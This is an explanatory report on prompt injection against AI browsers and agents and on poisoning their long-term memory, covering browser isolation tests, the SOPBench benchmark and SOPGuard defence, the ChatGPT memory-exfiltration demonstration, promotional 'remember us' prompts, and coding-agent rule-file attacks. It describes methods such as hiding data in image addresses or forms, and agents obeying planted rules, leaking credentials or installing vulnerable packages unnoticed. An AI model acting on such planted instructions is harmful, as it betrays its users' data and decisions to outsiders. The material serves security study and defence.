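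Unit 42 describes a dozen other cases in which web pages contained hidden or inconspicuous instructions for AI agents, such as to send $5,000 to a payment account, buy running shoes, delete a database or recommend a fake betting site. The payment requests would be riskiest for users whose agents browse while logged in to their accounts. But Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, not by how likely the instruction is to work, so it classifies even a one-line joke about deleting a database as critical. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of what it detected, and demands for irrelevant output 28.6%.

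Google's researchers also searched Common Crawl and were less alarmed by similar material. They found only a few attempts to steal data, none of them sophisticated, and thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to succeed. Most of the injections seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Google doesn't give the counts behind the percentage, so the increase could amount to a handful of pages.

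Researchers disagree about how organised this activity is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found ten malicious cases on live pages, including attempts at fraud and the theft of API keys (credentials programs use to access online services). Forcepoint's researchers argue in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that templates shared between websites suggest "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues also found much repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people copying a popular joke would produce a similar pattern.

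A planted page has no effect until a product retrieves it, and Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary malicious text never came up for natural queries in the document collections they tested. Some attackers already push their pages up the search results so that agents are more likely to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that did this, both discovered by the security company Zscaler. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Counting pages in an archive is a poor way to spot such campaigns, because a page at the top of the search results counts the same as one that nobody visits.

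## AI browsers and the separation between websites

An AI browser, or agentic browser, gives a language model access to the pages its user has open. A planted instruction can do more harm there than in a chatbot that only fetches public pages, because the browser is usually logged in to its user's email, bank and social media accounts. In some AI browsers the model only answers questions about a page, while in others it is an agent that clicks, types and moves between sites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, now discontinued, and Perplexity's Comet were built around a language model. Google, Microsoft and others have added models to existing browsers.

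### A bank tab and a hostile tab

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops scripts on one website from reading or changing pages from another. Suppose someone has their bank's website open in one tab and a hostile website in another, and the browser holds the cookie that shows the bank they have logged in. Without the policy, a script on the hostile site could read the account balance or fill in a payment form.

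An origin consists of the scheme (such as http or https), the host name, and the port number, which identifies a service on the host. A script can read data from another page only if all three match. Two pages on a bank's website normally share an origin, but the unencrypted (http) and encrypted (https) versions of a single page do not.

The policy also applies within a page. Many pages contain an iframe, a frame that displays a page from another website, such as an advertisement. If the surrounding page shows an email, a script in the advertisement can't read it.

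The policy restricts scripts, but a user can still copy an account number from the bank's tab and paste it into a form in the other tab. The browser treats this as the user's own decision.

An agent can carry information between sites much as a user can. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent in Atlas clicked and typed in the browser "just as you would". Text the agent reads on a bank's page enters the same context as text it reads on a hostile site. If an instruction on the hostile site leads the model to type the account balance into a form there, the browser treats this like any other typing. The same-origin policy does not block it, because no script has read another site's data, so the separation between the two sites depends on whether the model follows the instruction.

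### Tests of seven browsers

In late January and early February 2026, University of Washington computer scientists Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven AI browsers treated this boundary. They published the results that April in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*.

The researchers built web pages on two domains about a fictional Alice. One page listed cats as an animal Alice liked, and a frame on that page, loaded from the other domain, added horses. If an agent included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. When an agent did not do what the researchers asked, they tried at least three times in fresh chats. They could not always tell whether the agent was unable to do something or its model had refused.

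| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
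| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

All the agents could read pages as the logged-in user, although Atlas's Agent Mode needed a setting that let it use the user's logins. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

To steal data across sites in this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read one site's content and write to another. The researchers carried out the whole theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages. They asked the agent to summarize a page that contained a frame from another domain. The agent included the frame's text in its summary and entered the summary into a form on the outer page, which sent it to that page's owner.

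The embedded page could also steal text from the page around it. This is more worrying in practice than the reverse, because many sites display advertisements they did not write, while sites that hold private data often refuse to appear inside other pages or appear there without the user's login.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, but the researchers had no working injection for them and did not try to develop a sophisticated one. When they asked each agent to do what a page instructed, Atlas complied and the models in the other three refused. With Claude, they got an embedded page to change the page around it, but only after the researcher playing the user confirmed the action. They had turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking, which the product labels as high risk. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that has access to every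 site and can run its own scripts on any page, so a successful injection could do more damage there.

Less well-known products also have this weakness. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues found inadequate isolation between websites and the agent in both open-source AI browsers and all seven browser extensions they examined. Their attacks assumed that the attacker had already exploited a separate flaw in the browser.

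### What the stricter designs give up

Firefox gave its model the least access. The model received a page only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. Firefox then wrote a prompt containing the text of the outer page, but not of any frames, and showed that prompt to the user. The model could not click or type.

Copilot in Edge did not appear to receive frames and could not control a page, but it read other open tabs without requesting permission. Brave's assistant read other tabs only when the user added them to the request, and it did not read what the user had typed into a page.

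Even a better-written injection can't remove such a limit if it is part of the program, but a limit that comes from the model's training is less dependable. Atlas's ordinary mode left out the text of frames in the main tests but sometimes included it in early experiments, so the researchers suspect that its restriction came from the model.

The drawback is that these browsers can do much less for their users. None of the three could fill in a form. They also left out frames from the same site, even though the same-origin policy would have allowed them, so a summary could miss something the user considered part of the page. A planted instruction could still distort a summary in any of the three.

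### How the companies replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The objection has some basis, since the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, but the report concerned what happens after an injection succeeds. OpenAI itself expects some injections to succeed. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

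Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. The paper lists Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox as not having replied by publication, but a later University of Washington article reports that Perplexity declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, which found Edge to be among the more restrictive browsers but also criticised Copilot's free access to tabs.

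The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now. In answers written for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner are slightly milder, advising caution with AI browsers in general and with Claude for Chrome in particular, because it can run scripts.

### Four trust zones

In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a threat model (a map of what an attacker could reach and how) based on its own attacks on several AI browsers. The company does not name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate publication, so readers can't tell whether the flaws have been fixed.

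The model divides an AI browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, where the agent keeps the conversation and its working state
- third-party servers, mainly those that run the language model
- browsing origins, meaning the websites the user visits, each of which should be separate from the rest
- the external network, which includes sites and documents that an attacker controls.

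Every tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the unwanted movements into four classes:

| Class | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a malicious PDF |
| Context in | From the user's websites into the chat | The agent opens the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into the user's websites | The agent logs the user in to an account |
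| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address containing private data |

Injection alone can produce a false answer. Injection combined with "context out" can leak the conversation, and adding "context in" can leak private data from sites where the user is logged in. Trail of Bits compares the combination of all three to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's login attached.

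In one test, a malicious page led the agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user might then have entered private information there, thinking the account was their own. In another test, the researchers sent a direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them to the researchers.

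Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This protects the user's accounts but prevents the agent from working in them, unless the user logs in again. For the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would list the origin of every page and file that tools load into the conversation and apply these rules:

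1. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
2. If the list contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
3. If it contains several, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

The rules are easy to enforce and don't depend on recognising an injection, but they would prevent much of what people want from an agent. An agent that had read a recipe on one site could not then fill a basket at an online supermarket. The rules also don't fully cover the Instagram case. Trail of Bits notes that an agent able to write messages could send the stolen text through Instagram's own chat, and the data would then never leave the origin.

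### Measuring leaks with SOPBench

Neither study measured how often data crosses the boundary. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark for this, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. In its main tests, the agent first completes a task involving private data on one website, such as an airline or a pharmacy. It then carries out an ordinary task on a second page, where an attacker has planted an instruction to write the private data into that page. The researchers combined ten kinds of private source with five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages were imitations they generated with GPT-5.4, so no real user's data was at risk.

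The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent writes exactly the data the attacker requested. Partial leaks don't count.

The rates for BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, varied widely when it ran on GPT-5.4. With injections that the researchers wrote by hand, the rate was 3% for human-resources data written to Reddit but 100% for nine of the ten kinds of data written to Google Forms. Forms are used to collect information, which may make an improper request look normal. The researchers then had a language model revise the injections over repeated attempts, and the range of rates for Reddit rose from 3–42% to 31–73%.

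The researchers had to test Atlas and Comet by hand, so they ran each of the 50 combinations only three times, which is too few to compare individual combinations. Across all combinations, Atlas leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These rates are far higher than the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues found using models without tools and instructions that were often absurd. In SOPBench, the instructions fit the page and the task, the private data is already in the agent's history, and the agent's job includes writing something on the page. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to what a deliberate attacker could achieve than to what a typical user encounters.

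SOPBench also covers leaks without an attacker, which the researchers call passive violations. They placed a private page in a frame and asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. BrowserOS copied the framed data every time. This was arguably what the user had asked for, although a user might not realise that part of the page came from another site. The researchers saw no such leaks when BrowserOS visited the two pages one after the other without any planted text.

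### Tracking where data came from

To prevent both kinds of leak, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which keeps a record of provenance. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that data, such as an average of several bank balances, SOPGuard passes the labels on to the result.
3. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the origin of that page.
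4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

The second step is the hardest, because a summary or calculation may not contain any of the original words. SOPGuard prompts the language model to identify the earlier data it used. With GPT-5.4 or OpenAI's o3, the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of labels was at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with data from ten origins. Wang and colleagues also tested labeling every result with every site the agent had visited, much as Trail of Bits' list does, and found this inaccurate enough to cause many false alarms.

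SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in BrowserOS to zero for both attacks and passive leaks. On four sets of ordinary tasks, the browser showed no statistically significant change in performance, but it took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The baseline was not high, since the unmodified browser averaged between 0.16 and 0.53 out of 1 on the three general sets, depending on the task set and the model.

The figure of zero depends partly on the model's labels, because SOPGuard may let data through without asking the user if the model omits an origin. The labelling step also includes text from pages the agent has read, so an attacker who knew about SOPGuard could try to influence the labels. SOPGuard counts an approved transfer as the user's choice, so its protection also depends on people reading the warning. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that they will, citing earlier research in which users overlooked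 security warnings or grew tired of permission requests. SOPGuard would still interrupt users much less often than a system that asked about every action.

Like Trail of Bits' rules, SOPGuard allows data to move within a single origin. On a site such as Reddit, where strangers can post, it would not stop an agent from copying a user's private messages into a public comment.

### Limits in Chrome and OpenAI's products

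Google had described a related design for Chrome before these studies appeared. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome is meant to keep two lists of websites for each task. The agent can read sites on the first list, and can also click and type on sites on the second. The model doesn't receive text from a frame if its site is on neither list. A separate component selects the relevant sites without seeing any untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't directly cause it to add a site to the lists.

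Unlike Trail of Bits' rules, this would let an agent copy a list of ingredients from a recipe site to an online supermarket. But it could also let data pass between any two sites that a task needs, even if one of them contains a planted instruction.

Google has other checks for such cases. A second model receives only a description of each proposed action, not the page, and rejects any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide private data in an address, as Tenable did with Gemini's browsing tool. The agent asks the user before opening listed sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It is also supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

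Parker acknowledges that the first version of Chrome's site limits tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, a few weeks later, found Gemini reading frames from other domains. They also questioned how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and how well that decision would withstand malicious input.

According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome blocks the agent from some categories of sensitive sites, including banking. This protects accounts on those sites even if an injection succeeds, but not the user's data on permitted sites.

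When OpenAI launched Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported that users could have the agent work logged out of their accounts, and that "Watch Mode" was meant to keep them aware of what it did on sensitive sites. By December, OpenAI was also using an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses before criminals did. A February 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, made the agent more persistent on tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, but did not separate one site's data from another's.

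OpenAI then retired the browser, setting 9 August 2026 as its last day. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that Atlas's features moved to a ChatGPT desktop app. The app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts, and agents can also use a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing logins and open tabs. The Atlas results don't show how these replacements handle frames and tabs, but an agent with access to several logged-in sites still needs a way to keep their data separate. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advises companies to limit the agent to the accounts and pages each task requires.

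Users who want stronger protection can turn off the agent's web browsing. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June, disables live web browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). In November, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that researchers had extracted chats through a gap in this mode, which has since been patched.

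## Saved memories and personal history as carriers

Chrome's site limits and SOPGuard apply while an agent works on a task, but persistent memory can keep text after the task ends. If an assistant reads a web page on Monday and saves part of it as a fact about its user, the product may load that text on Thursday. Researchers call planting such text "memory poisoning."

### What products save and when they load it

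An assistant's memory can hold preferences, details of past work and explicit rules, according to Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant has one. It might record that a user likes short answers, who their main contacts are, or that they want sources cited. Some products also use personal records that were not saved as memories. One example is Google search history, to which Tenable's researchers added searches.

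Products differ in who or what writes the memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that talks to the user can also save memories, usually by calling a tool. In products built on Mem0, a memory system for developers, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to save. Coding agents often use plain text files instead. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and both the user and the agent can edit these files.

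Products also differ in how they load memories. ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the context, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, while Mem0 selects the memories closest in meaning to the user's question. A product can also have a second model choose the relevant ones. Coding agents load their main instruction file at the start of every session and open other files only when they seem useful. A planted memory therefore reaches every conversation in some products, but in others it is loaded only if it relates to what the user is asking about.

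### How a stranger's text becomes a user's preference

Suppose the kettle maker's page tells AI assistants to remember its brand. An assistant that complies may save a note, in its own words, that the user prefers that brand, with no mention of the page. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a 2026 paper on memory defences, calls this laundering, because the agent's summary removes the sign that the text came from the web. To a filter that later scans the memory, the note looks like an ordinary preference.

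Rewriting can also remove a condition that limited the original text or made it harmless. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. An agent saves the payment details but leaves out the date. When it handles an invoice on 13 July, it sends the money to an obsolete account.

Losing track of where a saved memory came from matters because a user's preference has more authority than a web page. A model would ignore a kettle maker's praise for its own product, but it has good reason to follow a memory that looks like the user's preference for that kettle.

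### Writing, surviving and changing a decision

A planted memory does harm only if the product saves it, keeps it and loads it at a relevant moment, and the model then acts on it. A single success rate can hide which of these steps attacks fail at. If a test starts with the planted text already in memory, it doesn't measure how easily an outsider could put it there.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps separately. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and used language models to improve the wording over repeated attempts. The chance that a whole attack succeeds is then roughly:

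P(saved) × P(loaded, if saved) × P(acted on, if loaded)

The table compares two of the six models. It covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, with a separate memory manager and a later task on a related subject.

| Step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product saved the memory | 5.5% | 82.5% |
| Product loaded it later | 94% | 95% |
| Model acted on it | 60% | 80% |
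| Product of the three | about 3% | about 63% |

Claude was much safer overall, mainly because so few planted memories were saved. When a planted memory was in the context, Claude acted on it more than half the time. Planted memories were far less dangerous when the later task was unrelated, because the memory manager then loaded only 13% to 18% of them across the six models.

A simpler attack, which put the instruction in a fake user review, worked at most 4.2% of the time on OpenAI's models. With the improved wording, GPT-5.5 used its memory tool to save 91.5% of the planted memories about actions and 99.8% of those about preferences and behaviour. It saved fewer planted memories when the researchers gave it memory set-ups like those of Claude and Gemini.

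The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the result confirms that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't give a typical success rate.

### The ChatGPT demonstration of 2024

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that prompt injection could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern, as Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

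In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, using the ChatGPT app for macOS. The user opened a malicious page, and ChatGPT saved an instruction from it to memory. From then on, ChatGPT put the user's messages and its own replies into the address of an invisible image, and loading the image sent them to Rehberger's server. This continued in new conversations because each one loaded the instruction from memory.

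The attack sent data out through images, a method that researchers had already used against Google's Bard. OpenAI had introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version of ChatGPT, and the macOS app launched without it. OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app stopped images from carrying data out, but Rehberger noted that websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

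In *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by another security company, Radware, ChatGPT read a shared file and saved instructions from it to its memory. It then leaked data before answering each of the user's questions. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on the live website show that outside documents could still plant memories in ChatGPT in 2026.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Some companies write promotional instructions meant to outlast a single conversation. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were using "Summarize with AI" buttons and links to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

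Clicking one of these buttons opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. If the assistant complies, a single click has a lasting effect, as with stored cross-site scripting.

The request also appears in the box where users type their own questions, so a product that takes instructions only from its user might not stop the attack. It would have to recognise that the user's message came from a website.

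Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to be cited more often in AI answers.

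These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether anyone received worse advice. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Microsoft's account of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

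Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that shows people advertisements they didn't ask for. The comparison seems fair, because someone who clicks a button for a summary hasn't agreed to a lasting change in their assistant's advice. The change would also be hard to notice, because a company that appears first in a list of recommendations may deserve to be there.

### Text already in a coding agent's files

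Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied what happens after malicious text has reached a coding agent's memory files. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code with two Claude models and Codex with two GPT models. Each planted rule had one of three goals:

- **Expose a credential:** add code that reads and prints the engineer's private key. The researchers put this rule in a file that loads automatically.
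- **Install a flawed package:** install an old version of a software package with known security holes. This rule was in a file of coding preferences that the agent had to choose to open.
- **Promote a brand:** recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asks about money. This rule was in a file of general instructions on behaviour.

The user then made an ordinary request that didn't mention the planted rule. Some trials had a single session. In others, the researchers ran a test session, an unrelated session and a second test session, keeping any changes the agent made to its files. They ran ten trials for each combination.

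| Goal and model | Success, single session | Success, first and second test sessions | Rule still in memory at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Expose a credential** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 60%, 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 30%, 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0%, 0% | 20% |
| **Install a flawed package** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80%, 10% | 100% |
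| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 70%, 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80%, 10% | 100% |
| **Promote a brand** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 10%, 0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0%, 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 40%, 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100%, 90% | 100% |

Each goal used a different file, so the table can't show whether the goal or the file made an attack easier. Ten trials are also too few for small differences to mean much.

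Models that resisted a rule did not always remove it. Opus never exposed the key, but it left the credential rule in place every time. When it noticed the credit card rule, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the lines. This is a sensible way to treat someone else's files, but if the user doesn't reply, the rule remains and a weaker model may follow it in a later session. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often replaced the credential rule with a safety rule.

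Some low success rates are misleading. Haiku and GPT-5.5 rarely installed the flawed package in the second test session because they had already installed it in the first. GPT-5.2 never installed it, but in one case it copied the instruction into its main instruction file, where every later session would load it, and told the user to install the package.

An agent's own earlier work can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Haiku exposed the key more often in the second session, when the project already contained code it had written while following the planted rule. The researchers think the existing code made the rule look less suspicious.

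When two different rules were planted, their order mattered. Opus installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that attack came before the credential attack, but in none when it came after. Across all the mixed sequences, Opus had the lowest average attack success rate, 18.3%, yet both rules survived in 93.3% of its trials.

Gadgil and colleagues also tried to make outside content change the agents' memory files. This did not easily work, perhaps because the agents treat those files as privileged. But the test was an initial exploration, and they give no success rate. The result also doesn't extend to the memory features of chat assistants, where Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher saving rates.

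Malicious text can get into a coding agent's files without an injection, because programmers share instruction files online and anyone who copies one adopts every rule in it. Gadgil and colleagues also describe an earlier demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory. Anthropic has since closed that route.

### Whose decisions a planted rule changes

An attack on an agent can harm people other than its user. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by potential victim: the user, the owner of the workspace or project, and people outside it. An attack on the user might change where a payment goes, one on a project's owner might weaken a setting, and one on an outsider might alter their score in a review.

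The benchmark has 288 cases, two-thirds of which deliver the rule indirectly, through material such as an imported file. In one example, a note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers check whether the agent has saved the rule, remove the note and start a new session. They then ask for a routine summary and see which company the agent names.

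They tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for the indirect cases over three repetitions:

| Agent and model | Kept the rule | Followed it later, if kept | Kept and followed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
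| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Save rates are high partly because the test prompts the agent to save the rule. The user's first request explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that doesn't save the rule gets one follow-up. An agent asked only to summarise the same file might save far less. The rates for following a saved rule are a better measure of what happens once the text is in memory.

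When OpenClaw kept the rule, it followed it in 79.0% of cases aimed at users, 64.6% of those aimed at project owners and 79.6% of those aimed at outsiders. For Claude Code, the rates were 64.2%, 51.1% and 64.2%. These rates measure wrong decisions rather than damage, since the agent wrote the attacker's choice into a document or plan but nobody lost money.

The wrong decisions would often have been hard to spot. In 55.7% of the cases with a saved rule, averaged across the four combinations, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and left nothing odd-looking in the record of its work. A monitor that looks for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss these cases.

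Separate tests with a single exposure and no follow-up produced lower rates. Claude Code with GPT-5 had a planted rule in memory in 50% of cases right after the exposure, and followed it in 35%. After four unrelated sessions, these rates had fallen only to 43% and 30%.

Images can also add instructions to a model's saved memories. When Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, viewed a test page where a seller's picture contained a request to prefer that seller in future, it saved the request to memory in 52.5% of cases. It later ranked that seller first in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% when the picture contained no such request.

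### Viewing and deleting memories

Developers can intervene when a product writes a memory, when it loads one, or when the model is about to act on one. *The Price of Safety* (2026) uses this grouping. Users can also view and delete individual memories in Copilot and ChatGPT, and both Microsoft and Rehberger recommend doing so regularly.

This helps when an entry is obviously wrong, but a planted preference for a particular supplier may look like something the user once said. Microsoft acknowledges that users who suspect a problem may not know how to check for it. Neither Microsoft nor Rehberger tested how often people find planted entries.

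Having an agent clean up its own memory is also risky. Chen and colleagues tested every combination of two agents, four memory systems and three models. On average, planted content got into memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended result in 50.3%. When the researchers then gave the agents a general request to repair their memories, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56.1%.

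No memory system was consistently best at allowing clean repairs. A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes, allowed a clean repair in 93.3% of cases with one combination of agent and model but only 21.2% with another.

Planted memories are easier to delete if each memory is stored with its source. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions and then withdrew every document that had contained planted text. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted items the assistant had saved remained, depending on the model, while none remained with source records. Because the records covered whole sessions, deletion could also remove correct facts from the same session, and Motwani didn't measure how many good memories were lost.

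### Asking before saving or before acting

Gadgil and colleagues recommend that agents get explicit approval before changing their most important memory files, but they did not test this recommendation. A user asked to approve saving a supplier's account number may not know whether the number is right or will ever matter.

An easier approach is to tell the model not to save memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple instruction barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the planted memories about preferences and behaviour. An optimised instruction reduced the rate to zero. But when the attacker adapted to the optimised instruction, the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

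A more basic weakness of scanning memories for suspicious words is that many poisoned entries look like valid facts or policies, which is why agents store them (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026). In Motwani's simulation, a keyword filter on new memories did not change the results.

Motwani tested a different kind of confirmation, in which the product asks the user when a memory from an outside source is about to affect a payment or cause the product to send data to someone. The user sees the remembered value and its source. Asking at this point avoids questions about memories that never matter and gives the user a specific decision to check.

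### Source labels, shown or enforced

The confirmations in Motwani's simulation depend on source labels. The product labels what the user says as trusted and anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. Untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions.

Motwani compared three versions of the assistant: one without trust labels on memories, one that showed the labels but left their use up to the model, and one that enforced them. In the enforced version, an untrusted memory could not trigger an action without the user's approval, and the product never merged it with a trusted memory. Motwani tested each model on 150 planted items, such as false account details.

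| Model | Attack success: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct without asking, no attacker: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
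| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only 6% of the planted items here, but it kept more than half of the planted rules in MemHarmBench's image test. A model's resistance in one set-up therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another.

When the labels were shown, four of the models almost never used an untrusted memory. Llama still used one in nearly every case where no trusted entry was available, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so in about two-thirds. When a trusted entry was also available, every model that used a memory chose the trusted one. A developer who relies on labels alone depends on the current model, and any later replacement, to follow them.

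*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping source records outside the memory text and checking them before a risky action. According to Motwani, the paper found that several small models could still be misled when source information appeared in the text, but the separate check worked.

Enforcement also meant asking users about legitimate information. Suppliers do send new account details by email, and the simulated assistant needed 15 such facts to handle 105 requests. It had to ask the user about each fact once, when it first mattered, and the product then treated the fact as the user's own statement. Every model therefore completed 86% of requests without asking. The number of questions depends on how many outside facts an assistant needs, so someone who pays the same few suppliers every month would be asked less often.

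Labels without enforcement were more annoying for users of the cautious models. The product periodically merged memories on the same subject, and a user's answer could inherit an older entry's untrusted label. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 then asked for details the user had already given.

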